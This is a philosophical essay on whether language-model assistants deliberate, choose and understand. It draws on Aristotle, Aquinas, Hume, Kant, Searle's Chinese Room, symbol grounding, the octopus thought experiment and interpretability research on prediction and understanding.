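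This seems to class the assistant with clocks. But a clockmaker decides what each wheel will do, whereas the developers of a language model choose an objective and a training procedure without knowing which mechanism will result. The order in the assistant's behaviour may still come from them, or from the people who wrote its training text, but the comparison with a clock doesn't establish that. Having a maker doesn't rule out free judgement either. Aquinas believes that God moves the human will and that the will is still free, because a free cause need not be its own first cause. He says this about God, who moves each thing according to its nature, and he might well have rejected the same claim about engineers.

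The line between instinct and comparison is more useful here, and a trained system could fall on either side of it. If training merely linked phrases like "false invoice" with refusal, the assistant resembles the sheep. It would refuse even if the manager were testing the software with an imaginary client, and it would miss a fraud described in bland terms. It would come much closer to comparing reasons if its answer depended on whether the client was real, who stood to lose money, and whether the manager might have records that the timesheets lacked. Experimenters could test this by varying these facts one at a time. Two copies of a model may also give different answers because the software samples tokens at random, but that variation would not count as comparison, because a sheep that fled at random would be no freer than one that always fled.

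Aquinas would deny that any machine compares reasons, because he thinks only an intellect can. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* draws on the *Summa* to argue that animals do deliberate and choose, but in nonrational and imperfectly voluntary ways, and always for the sake of particular goods in their own environments. Someone might give a similar account of the assistant, though a language model handles, in text, a far wider range of situations than any sheep meets.

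### Liberty and causation

David Hume asks for much less. In the *Enquiry*, he defines liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". We can stay still if we choose to, and move if we choose to. Everyone who is not in chains has this liberty. Constraint takes it away, but causation doesn't. Hume thinks human motives produce actions quite regularly, and observes that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon can't expect to find it there an hour later. Yet nobody excuses the thief on the ground that the theft was predictable. Hume even thinks that blame requires causation, since we would have no reason to blame a person for an action that came from nothing lasting in their character.

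Hume would therefore not be troubled that the assistant is a machine whose refusal engineers could have predicted. He would ask whether it could have sent the invoice if it had been inclined to. An engineer can answer that by checking whether the invoicing tool worked and whether the model had permission to use it. He would also ask whether the refusal came from a lasting disposition, which experimenters could test by repeating the request in different words and under different kinds of pressure.

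A will is harder to find in the assistant. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes the will as an impression we feel when we knowingly begin a movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. He thinks animals have wills like ours, so he doesn't require the deliberation that Aristotle does, but he does require feeling. No log records whether the assistant feels anything. We could keep Hume's definition of liberty and let "will" mean whatever internal state leads a system to act. The assistant would then easily meet the definition, but so would a chess program, which suggests that this version leaves out much of what people mean by choice.

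### Acting on a law

Immanuel Kant objected in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that freedom of this kind, which consists only in being moved from within, is no better than the freedom of a turnspit. A turnspit is a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once someone has wound it up.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, which means acting on principles. An accountant who refuses to falsify an invoice may act on the principle that one should not bill for work nobody did. She can ask whether everyone could act on the opposite principle. If everyone sent false invoices whenever it was profitable, nobody would trust an invoice enough to pay it, and the fraud would no longer work. Kant makes almost the same argument about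 a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep.

Kant also argues that a rational being has to regard itself as free when it acts. While the accountant is making up her mind, she can't treat the answer as something that outside causes have already settled, because then she would have nothing to decide. A colleague who knows her well may predict that she will refuse, and she may even agree, but she still has to work out whether she should. Kant concludes that a being that can act only under this idea of freedom is really free from a practical point of view. He doesn't claim to have shown that its actions have no causes.

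This raises the doubt that a predictive system serving as an assistant may work out what a good assistant would probably say, and output that. It would then be doing what the colleague does, not what the accountant does. The doubt is reasonable, but the model's use of probabilities cannot confirm it, because after post-training those probabilities are no longer simply forecasts.

Kant would need to know that the assistant declined because of a principle, not merely in conformity with one. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, perhaps out of honesty or because it is good for business. Experimenters could try to separate such motives by making the fraud profitable and safe. They could also test whether the assistant's stated principle governs what it does in other cases, such as a false expenses claim. Kant believed that people could not be certain that duty alone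 had moved them, even in their own case, so he would have to accept less than certainty about a machine too.

It is still harder to establish whether the assistant regards itself as free. It can write that it was free to decide, but it learned to write from people who say such things about themselves. Kant does not rely on such statements for humans either. He argues that we have to attribute the idea of freedom to every rational being that has a will. He would therefore need to establish whether the assistant has a will, meaning a capacity to act on principles, and the experiments on its principles bear directly on that.

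### Ends of one's own

All four philosophers were thinking mainly of living beings that pursue their own ends. Someone could object that an assistant has only the ends other people gave it, and this matters most for Aristotle.

Choice requires ends because deliberation has to start from something. Thought moves nothing without desire, and Aristotle observes that people with no fixed aim tend not to deliberate. He also thinks that choice ultimately aims at living well. As Price explains, a weak-willed person can deliberate about how to get what he craves and still not act on a choice, because he is going against his own idea of acting well. Living well is the good of a living thing. A coat can be good, Aristotle says, because it has a function and a use, but nothing goes well or badly for it. In the *Physics*, he contrasts natural things, which have a source of movement and rest in themselves,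 with things that people make. If someone planted a bed and it sprouted, the shoot would be wood, not another bed.

Goals that came from training could probably replace natural ends as starting points for deliberation. People do not choose their final end either. Aquinas says that we desire happiness by nature and that this desire is not subject to free judgement. Aristotle argues that even if nature fixed how the end appears to each person, virtue and vice would still be voluntary, because people would still adopt the means themselves. By the same reasoning, an assistant could deliberate about how to keep the accounts honest even though training had fixed that goal, provided it really had the goal. Aristotle's description of deliberation suggests that an assistant with the goal would find new means when the old ones failed and give up when nothing would work. A goal that appears only in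 the prompt is a weaker candidate, since whoever writes the prompt can delete it.

It is much less clear that training could give the assistant a good of its own. Honest billing benefits the client, and perhaps the company, but it is hard to say what living well would mean for the assistant, or how a fraud could make its life worse. Developers might train it to preserve itself, but that would not make survival good for it, just as training it to praise a brand of coffee would not make the coffee good for it. If Aristotle is right that choice aims at living well, a system with no good of its own could deliberate competently without ever making a choice.

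Aristotle links choice to living well partly because he is explaining virtue, and a person's choices show what she takes a good life to be. Someone who only wants to know whether the assistant weighed reasons and acted on the result can ignore that link. Ignoring it is riskier when deciding whether to praise or blame the assistant, and modern philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires having something at stake.

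Kant would treat the goals an AI assistant gets from training much as he treats hunger or ambition. People don't choose these inclinations, but he thinks a person acts freely on one only if she makes it her principle to do so. To act freely, the assistant would therefore have to be able to ask whether it should act on the goal its developers gave it, and to reject that goal if it found good reason to.

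## The view that prediction differs in kind from understanding

An accounting assistant can't deliberate about a false invoice unless it understands what an invoice is. Many philosophers and linguists deny that a system trained on text understands even that. They think prediction deals only with the form of language, that is, which marks appear in which order, while understanding concerns what the marks are about. If they are right, a system could learn to predict text perfectly without coming any closer to understanding it.

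### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't by using a stored "script" of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story. Searle rejected this claim, which he called "strong AI", but had no objection to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

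Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room while people passed him batches of Chinese characters. He has rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers, but the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. Since he has everything in the Chinese case that the program could give a computer, he concludes that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

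Searle later put the general argument as three premises, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine that does.

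David Chalmers parodied Searle's Chinese room argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. In the parody, recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake in both arguments is to treat following a recipe or running a program as purely formal, when each is a physical process. Searle could answer that the flour and butter make a cake crumbly, and that nobody can follow the recipe with sand. This is fair, but it turns his argument into a claim about which materials can produce understanding, and the Chinese room story provides no evidence about that.

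### The system and the robot

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that a subsystem of the man understands it. He argues that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his own stomach also processes information in some sense, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

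This answer assumes that Searle would have to understand whatever a system inside him understood. The philosopher David Cole disputed this by imagining that the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not draw on Searle's own memories or beliefs, so if anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone else. Searle therefore can't infer from his own failure to understand Chinese that nothing there understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the *virtual mind reply*. It doesn't show that a second mind exists, and Searle could point out that the only reason to believe in one is the quality of the answers.

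Supporters of the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but think that one with a camera and limbs might. Searle says this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection to the world, which doesn't show that every connection would be wrong. Fodor's objection is a good one, because the signals in a person's optic nerve don't resemble the objects that caused them either, and the person can understand without anyone inside the head knowing where the signals came from.

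### From a rule book to a trained network

Schank's team wrote their script by hand, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model answers a question about a restaurant. The model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers and has no entry for "hamburger" that anyone could look up. Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought neural networks were different.

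The Churchlands compared the Chinese Room to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet. No light appears, so he decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is producing such waves, but he moves the magnet far too slowly for them to be visible. The Churchlands thought our intuitions about a man with a rule book might be just as unreliable. A modern network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token, so a man who did one every second without sleeping would take over 6,000 years to produce a token. Daniel Dennett thought that such slowness would rule out intelligence. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems to be right, since a person whose brain ran a thousand times slower would still know what a hamburger is. But a process that long is hard to imagine, which gives us a reason not to trust our first impression of the room.

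Searle considered something close to a neural network in 1980. He imagined a man working a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he thought, although together they would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity. He could say the same of a language model, because a man with a pencil could do its arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Searle could report not understanding Chinese in the original Chinese room, but with the pipes he relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. He later adapted the room in two ways to attack neural networks, and Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that both adaptations are fallacious.

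Training also gives the network a history, and some philosophers think content depends on history. Fred Dretske held that a state is really about something only if evolution or learning gave it that role, and that most states of machines people build only appear to be about something. A state the network learned might meet this condition, though Schank's script could not. This wouldn't persuade Searle, who thinks content comes from the causal powers of the brain.

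### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the characters, but someone with no first language would go from definition to definition without learning what any of them meant. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*, where grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. He thought people had to learn some words directly through the senses and could then build others from them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

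In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses a similar point against the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning observed that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai still learns something when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. He argued that meaning consists of connections between linguistic forms, and concluded that language models learn meanings too. Durt replies that the description helps only because the listener already knows something about India and oboes. He says a language model has only *co-text*, the surrounding words, and lacks *context*, which includes the situation in which people use them.

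Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the most influential version of the argument in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to get across. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may intend the listener to close a window, and windows are not part of language. A system trained only on text sees one half of each pair, so Bender and Koller concluded that it could not learn the relation.

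Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can avoid detection by praising the idea. Then she writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with only some sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail, because it has no idea what "bear" and "stick" refer to. In an appendix, they put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies.

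This has not held up as a prediction about language models. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". But the octopus had read only the chat of two islanders, whereas a language model's training text includes safety leaflets and accounts of bear attacks. A model could do well by restating a leaflet, so the bear question is no longer a good test. A better test would be to describe a device that nobody has built and ask what happens when one part breaks.

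Bender and Koller can still make a claim that doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They said the islander was the one who made sense of the octopus's successful small talk, and they could say the same of good advice about bears. But if success would not have shown that the octopus understood, its failure was never central to the argument, which has to rest on the definition of meaning.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a *stochastic parrot*, which became the sceptical view's slogan. They argued that a model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Durt, also a sceptic, objects that this doesn't explain how repeated fragments could add up to a reply that fits the question. His own explanation is that people produced the training text in meaningful situations, so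 its patterns reflect those situations.

This also counts against an argument in Krzanowski (2025), *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*. Krzanowski argues that fluency has nothing to do with meaning, because a model trained on grammatical nonsense would still be fluent. That may be true of fluency, but such a model could not give correct instructions for treating a burn or identify which metals float on water. An ordinary model can, because people who knew about burns and metals wrote some of its training text. The meaning of that text therefore affects what the model does, even if the model does not understand it.

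### Words without a speaker

A sign that reads "Bears in this area" is true or false even if a machine printed it. Philosophers say the sign has *derived* intentionality, because it is about bears only through the people who use and interpret it. A hiker's fear of bears has *original* intentionality, because it is about bears in its own right. Searle holds that computers can have only the derived kind. Several recent theories try to explain how a language model's words could be meaningful, and they disagree about whether the model must mean anything by them.

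Saul Kripke pointed out that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which is false because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. When they say "Peano", they still refer to Peano and not to Dedekind, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model could be part of such a chain. If so, it differs from the ant in a story by Hilary Putnam, which happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it wanders across the sand. The ant has no connection to Churchill, whereas the model produces "Peano" because people have used that name for Peano.

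Kripke added that a speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got it from, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around this problem. Koch argues that a language model's design can take the place of the intention, since developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, which might mean that a tape recorder can do so too. Either view could explain why "Peano" on the screen refers to Peano, but neither implies that the model itself means Peano by it. Emma Borg accepts this explicitly. She thinks that a model's sentences inherit their meaning from the linguistic community, but that the model lacks original intentionality.

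Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use a theory called *conceptual role semantics*, on which a concept's meaning depends on its place in a network of inferences. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and so does "justice", although it doesn't name anything one could point to. Text contains a lot of evidence about how people connect such concepts, so a model could learn their roles without seeing anything. Some of the meaning would then be inside the model, unlike on a theory of borrowed names.

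But roles learned from text can't settle what every word refers to. Suppose there were an exact mirror image of our world, with the same sequences of words in its libraries. What its inhabitants called "left" would be what we call right. A model trained there could have the same weights as one trained here, so nothing inside either model determines which direction "left" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill could adopt Mandelkern and Linzen's answer that the community using a word determines what it refers to. Millière and Buckner also object that Ned Block's version of the theory required roles that link sensory input to behaviour, which a text-only system does not straightforwardly have. They doubt, too, whether statistical connections between words amount to inferences.

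Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on meaningful text without meaning anything themselves. They call this view *bibliotechnism* and identify a serious problem for it. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and introduce a new name for part of the picture. No earlier speaker used the name for that part, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if beliefs and intentions provide the best workable explanation of a model's behaviour, then the model has them, including the intention to name something. This could give the sceptic's opponents a speaker whose intention fixes what the name refers to, but only if being the best explanation is enough for having an intention. Searle would say that the intention exists only in the observer's interpretation. Pepp suggests a more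 modest answer, a basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind, but a sceptic will want evidence that a model has it.

### Images, tools and feedback

Many current models also take images and sound as input, and agents can act and get results back. Durt thinks this changes little, because even a video file reaches the model as text. This is misleading, because the numbers a model computes from a photograph of a bear depend on light from the bear, whereas someone can write a description of a bear without there being one.

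Harnad originally required that some symbols be connected to things through the senses, and a model that reliably tells photographs of horses from photographs of cows meets at least part of that requirement. Bender and Koller also allowed that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data showed what speakers were trying to convey. Tools also help, because an agent that runs its own program and gets an error message is corrected by the computer's behaviour rather than by somebody's description of it.

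Next-token prediction doesn't seem to give a network's internal states the function of tracking the world, because it trains them only to track text. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can give the states that function. But people sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood, and training would then favour states that track what people believe rather than what is true.

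All this weakens the grounding argument but barely affects the Chinese Room, because Searle allowed for a camera from the start. Harnad himself came to think that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. Krzanowski argues that consciousness would not be enough either. He imagines a person who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean, and concludes that understanding also requires commitment to the truth of what one says. But the copier would begin to understand the signs if someone put pictures beside them and corrected his guesses, so the case seems to better support Harnad's original point.

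### What a sceptic can still claim

A sceptic therefore can't rely on language models failing at questions about bears, and should probably concede that the models' words mean something. The sceptic can still claim that nothing in the machine means those words, however good its answers are and whatever instruments it has. Whether any observation could count against this claim depends on what the sceptic thinks is missing.

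For Searle, understanding depends on the brain's causal power to produce intentionality. He says that whether something made of other materials could have that power is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But he would not accept behaviour as evidence. He says we would find it irresistible to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, but should stop as soon as we learned that it ran a program. Biologists can test for photosynthesis because they know what it produces. If good answers don't count as evidence of understanding, nobody knows what to measure. Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the problem by imagining surgeons replacing a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that do the same job. If Searle is right, she would go on talking exactly as before but would gradually stop meaning anything by it, and no listener could tell. The Stanford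 Encyclopedia concludes that "real" understanding of this sort would be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that no behaviour could count as evidence that a chatbot understands, and says this is "by design". In his view, people who assert something take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold them to, whereas with a chatbot only the human side does any of this. He concludes that the machine lacks a position in this practice, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. Understanding doesn't seem to depend on having such a position, since a prisoner whom no court allows to testify still understands the question. In this respect it differs from being a notary, which no test of skill can show because it depends on an appointment.

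Krzanowski's requirement is easier to test. He says that a system that understands is sensitive to error and can recognise its own mistakes. He grants that it is logically possible that a complex enough organisation could give rise to the commitments he has in mind. Experimenters could check whether a model withdraws a claim when evidence counts against it, and whether it then stops relying on that claim elsewhere. Asking the model whether it understands would be much less useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, and minutes later said it did not truly understand meaning.

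A sceptic who wants a testable claim can also make a narrower one, that a language model's internal states track only words, not the things they describe. Researchers can test this by altering those states, as they have done with networks trained on the board game Othello. But a sceptic who gives up the claim when such tests contradict it has also given up the view that prediction and understanding must differ in kind.

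## The view that learning to predict can produce understanding

Some AI researchers disagree with the sceptics and think a system can't become really good at predicting text without understanding some of what the text is about. The best-known defender of this view is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built GPT-4.

In Scale AI's interview *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021), Sutskever said the idea was one of the reasons OpenAI began working on language models. He imagined a reader in the last chapter of a mystery novel, where the next few words will reveal who someone is. Most readers can only narrow it down to two people, but one who has thought carefully about the book can say which is more likely. Two years later, in a conversation that Thompson (2023) transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he gave a simpler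 version in which the system has to predict one word, the criminal's name, just as the detective is about to reveal it to everybody.

From grammar alone, the system could predict only that a name comes next, and by counting words it would pick whichever character the author mentions most. To do better, it seems the system has to put the clues together. But a person who had read a thousand detective novels could ignore the clues and still do quite well by picking the helpful friend nobody has suspected. One correct guess is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and the argument needs many varied cases.

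### From prediction to a model of the world

The argument has four steps:

1. The world shapes what people write.
2. Over enough varied cases, a compact account of what shaped the text is a cheaper way to predict it than storing each case separately.
3. Training favours whatever lowers the loss.
4. Training can therefore produce such an account inside a network.

The argument's first step, that text carries information about the world, is hard to deny, and even a sceptic like Durt accepts it. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) calls the texts "tightly tethered to the world". Sutskever gives the example of a model that has never processed an image but can still identify red as more like orange than like blue, because the way people write about colours reflects how those colours look.

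However, the world shapes text only through the people who write it. To predict what members of a flat-earth forum will post, a model needs to represent what they believe, and knowing the Earth's true shape helps little. Sutskever accepts this and includes people's hopes and motivations among the things a model learns about. But a model that learns this way could represent a false belief very accurately without representing it as false.

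The third step doesn't assume that anyone trains the model to represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that pretraining directly rewards a model for plausible continuations, not for representing the world or the truth. The question is whether models come to represent the world because doing so helps them produce those continuations. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued elsewhere that beliefs could help in this way, and that experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has any. For example, a model that believed that Paris is the capital of France and that the Seine flows through Paris could predict "Seine" after many different sentences, including some nobody had written before.

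An early experiment at OpenAI encouraged Sutskever. His colleagues trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, even though nobody had labelled the reviews. Tracking the reviewer's opinion presumably helped the network predict the text, because a satisfied customer who has typed "I would" is likely to continue differently from an angry one.

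### Learning to add

Simple addition shows why a compact account can be cheaper, and also where the argument is weak. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 8,100 ordered pairs. Their sums run from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible answers. Suppose a network has to predict what comes after "36 + 59 =", and treat each answer as a single token. It is convenient here to measure the loss in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2, so that guessing the result of a fair coin toss costs one bit. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers pays

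$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{179} \approx 7.5 \text{ bits}$$

per question. It can save a little by learning that middling sums are more common, since 90 pairs add up to 109 and only one adds up to 20. But if it ignores the question and relies on these frequencies, it still pays about 7.2 bits.

If the training data contain half of the pairs, a network that memorises them has a prediction loss of zero on those and 7.5 bits on each of the others, or about 3.7 bits on average. Its table takes up roughly 30,000 bits. A network that ignores the order of the numbers could cover all 8,100 pairs with 4,095 entries. A network that adds column by column needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Its loss is almost zero on every pair, including those not in the training data.

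The table and the rule do equally well on the training pairs, though, so something else has to favour the rule, such as a network too small to hold the table or a steady supply of new pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which developers trained a small network to add numbers on a loop of 113, so that 55 + 71 makes 13, just as 9 + 5 makes 2 on a clock. The network first memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add the rotations. Across training runs, this change occurred only when the developers also penalised large weights, which discouraged memorisation.

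A network can also get most of the benefit of a rule without learning it. Suppose it adds each column of a sum correctly but can't tell when to carry. For 36 + 59, it would split its prediction between 85 and 95. Since 45% of pairs require carrying, its loss would be about one bit, down from the original 7.5, even though it hasn't learned the part of addition that children find hardest. If it also learned to estimate the size of the total, and so picked the right candidate 99 times out of 100, its loss would fall to about 0.08 bits. Learning to carry could then reduce the loss very little.

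Real models seem to do something similar. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. A third finds the last two digits, and together the three make 95 the most probable answer. People sometimes check a bill in much the same way. But an estimate that is good enough for two-digit numbers may be too rough for the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, whereas column addition also works for those.

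The argument shows that training can produce a compact account of what shaped the text, but not that a low loss requires one. Gomes and Shyam mention that researchers can predict fairly accurately how far the loss will fall as models and training sets grow, but not how well the models will do on tests of reasoning. We should expect this difference if a network can lower its loss in several ways and only some of them help with reasoning.

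### Understanding as compression

If a network does find a compact rule, we can still ask whether it understands anything. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. As Wei (2026) explains in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, someone who understands a subject has a compact representation of its structure, from which she can recover the facts she needs, rather than a long list of separate facts. A pupil who can add in columns understands addition better than one who has memorised the table, even if both get full marks.

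Not every compact representation amounts to understanding. Wei considers a forest fire that lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line might have caused. "One of those four things caused it" is brief and covers every possibility, but it loses the information about which one started this fire. A ZIP file of a physics textbook keeps all the information, but nobody can use it to answer a question about physics without restoring the book and reading it. Wilkenfeld's account requires a representation that the system can use, so it can exclude the ZIP file.

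A pocket calculator is a harder case. Its circuits contain a compact procedure for addition, which it uses to produce any sum that fits on its display. On the compression account, it seems to understand addition to some extent. This is less absurd if the extent is small. The calculator can't work out that a shopkeeper has given the wrong change, or notice that adding is a quick way of counting. Wilkenfeld could say that a child who can do these things recovers much more from what she knows. Searle would reject the whole approach, because he holds that running a program, however compact, isn't enough for understanding.

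### Three kinds of understanding in a network

Beckmann and Queloz try to say what the mechanisms inside a language model would have to do for the model to understand. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what the system connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. It requires a *feature*, a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, that responds to all of them. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could do the same, so they also checked that the strongest activations came only from this bridge. The feature must also affect what the model does. When the researchers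 set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features in ways that match the facts. Knowing that Marie Curie was a physicist takes information about the world, whereas knowing that bachelors are unmarried takes only the concept of a bachelor. A model needs learned weights through which the feature for Curie activates the feature for physicists. Beckmann and Queloz also include tracking facts that change, as a network trained on Othello tracks the positions of the discs.

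*Principled understanding* connects many facts through whatever unifies them. It requires a *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out a procedure for a whole class of cases, such as the one that adds numbers by rotation. Language models have a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text, for example, the circuit predicts "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. Although this circuit is general enough to work even with random words, Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it repeats a sequence without connecting any facts.

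They think the circuit that adds by rotation meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. This seems too generous, because although the circuit relies on a truth of trigonometry, nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could explain why that truth holds or apply it to anything else. Aristotle would have compared it to a healer whose remedy always works, but who doesn't know why. The network still has much more than a memorised table, and it is fair to call the difference "principled".

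Beckmann and Queloz themselves warn that the understanding that training produces may be very unlike human understanding. Training places little limit on how many mechanisms a model develops, so the model ends up with a "motley mix", some principled and some very crude, all working on the same problem at once. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. In one model, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice the shortcut and override it. They also think people look for a few principles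 that cover many cases, whereas models have little central control of this kind.

If this is right, it helps explain why we learn less from a model's good test score than from a person's. The model may have solved some of the problems with the proper method and others with shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the answers. Even if we found the circuit that carries out the proper method, we couldn't be sure it would determine the model's next answer, because the shortcuts may outweigh it.

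Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from *fluid* understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem. They say that models have difficulty with fluid understanding, and cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Later reasoning models have done much better on the original puzzles, so the claim is out of date for those. Their scores are good evidence that models can find some new rules, but can't show whether they find them as people do.

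### The predictive brain

Hume traced most of our expectations to custom, and many neuroscientists now give prediction a larger role in the mind. According to *predictive processing*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and works by reducing its prediction errors. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which send back whatever the predictions failed to match.

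Suppose someone picks up a milk carton that she expects to weigh 1,000 grams, but it is nearly empty and the signals from her arm indicate 200. In a simple version of the theory, her brain revises its estimate by the rule

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + w \times (\text{signal} - \text{prediction})$$

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more reliable the brain takes the signal to be. If *w* is 0.9, the new estimate is 1,000 − 720, or 280 grams. With a much lower *w*, as when her arm is numb, she would go on thinking for longer that the carton was full.

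Prediction also plays a part in language. Gomes and Shyam cite research on how people anticipate the next words while they listen. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever suggested that if artificial neurons are not very different from biological ones, a large network that predicts the next word well may not be very different from a person speaking.

Even if brains understand by predicting, language models don't necessarily understand just because they also predict. Birds fly by pushing air downwards, but a ceiling fan pushes air downwards without flying. If predictive processing is true, it shows at most that prediction doesn't exclude understanding, which would still be enough to refute the argument that a system can't understand *because* it only predicts. But the theory is disputed, and some critics complain that its defenders can fit it to almost any behaviour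 by choosing suitable predictions and values of *w*.

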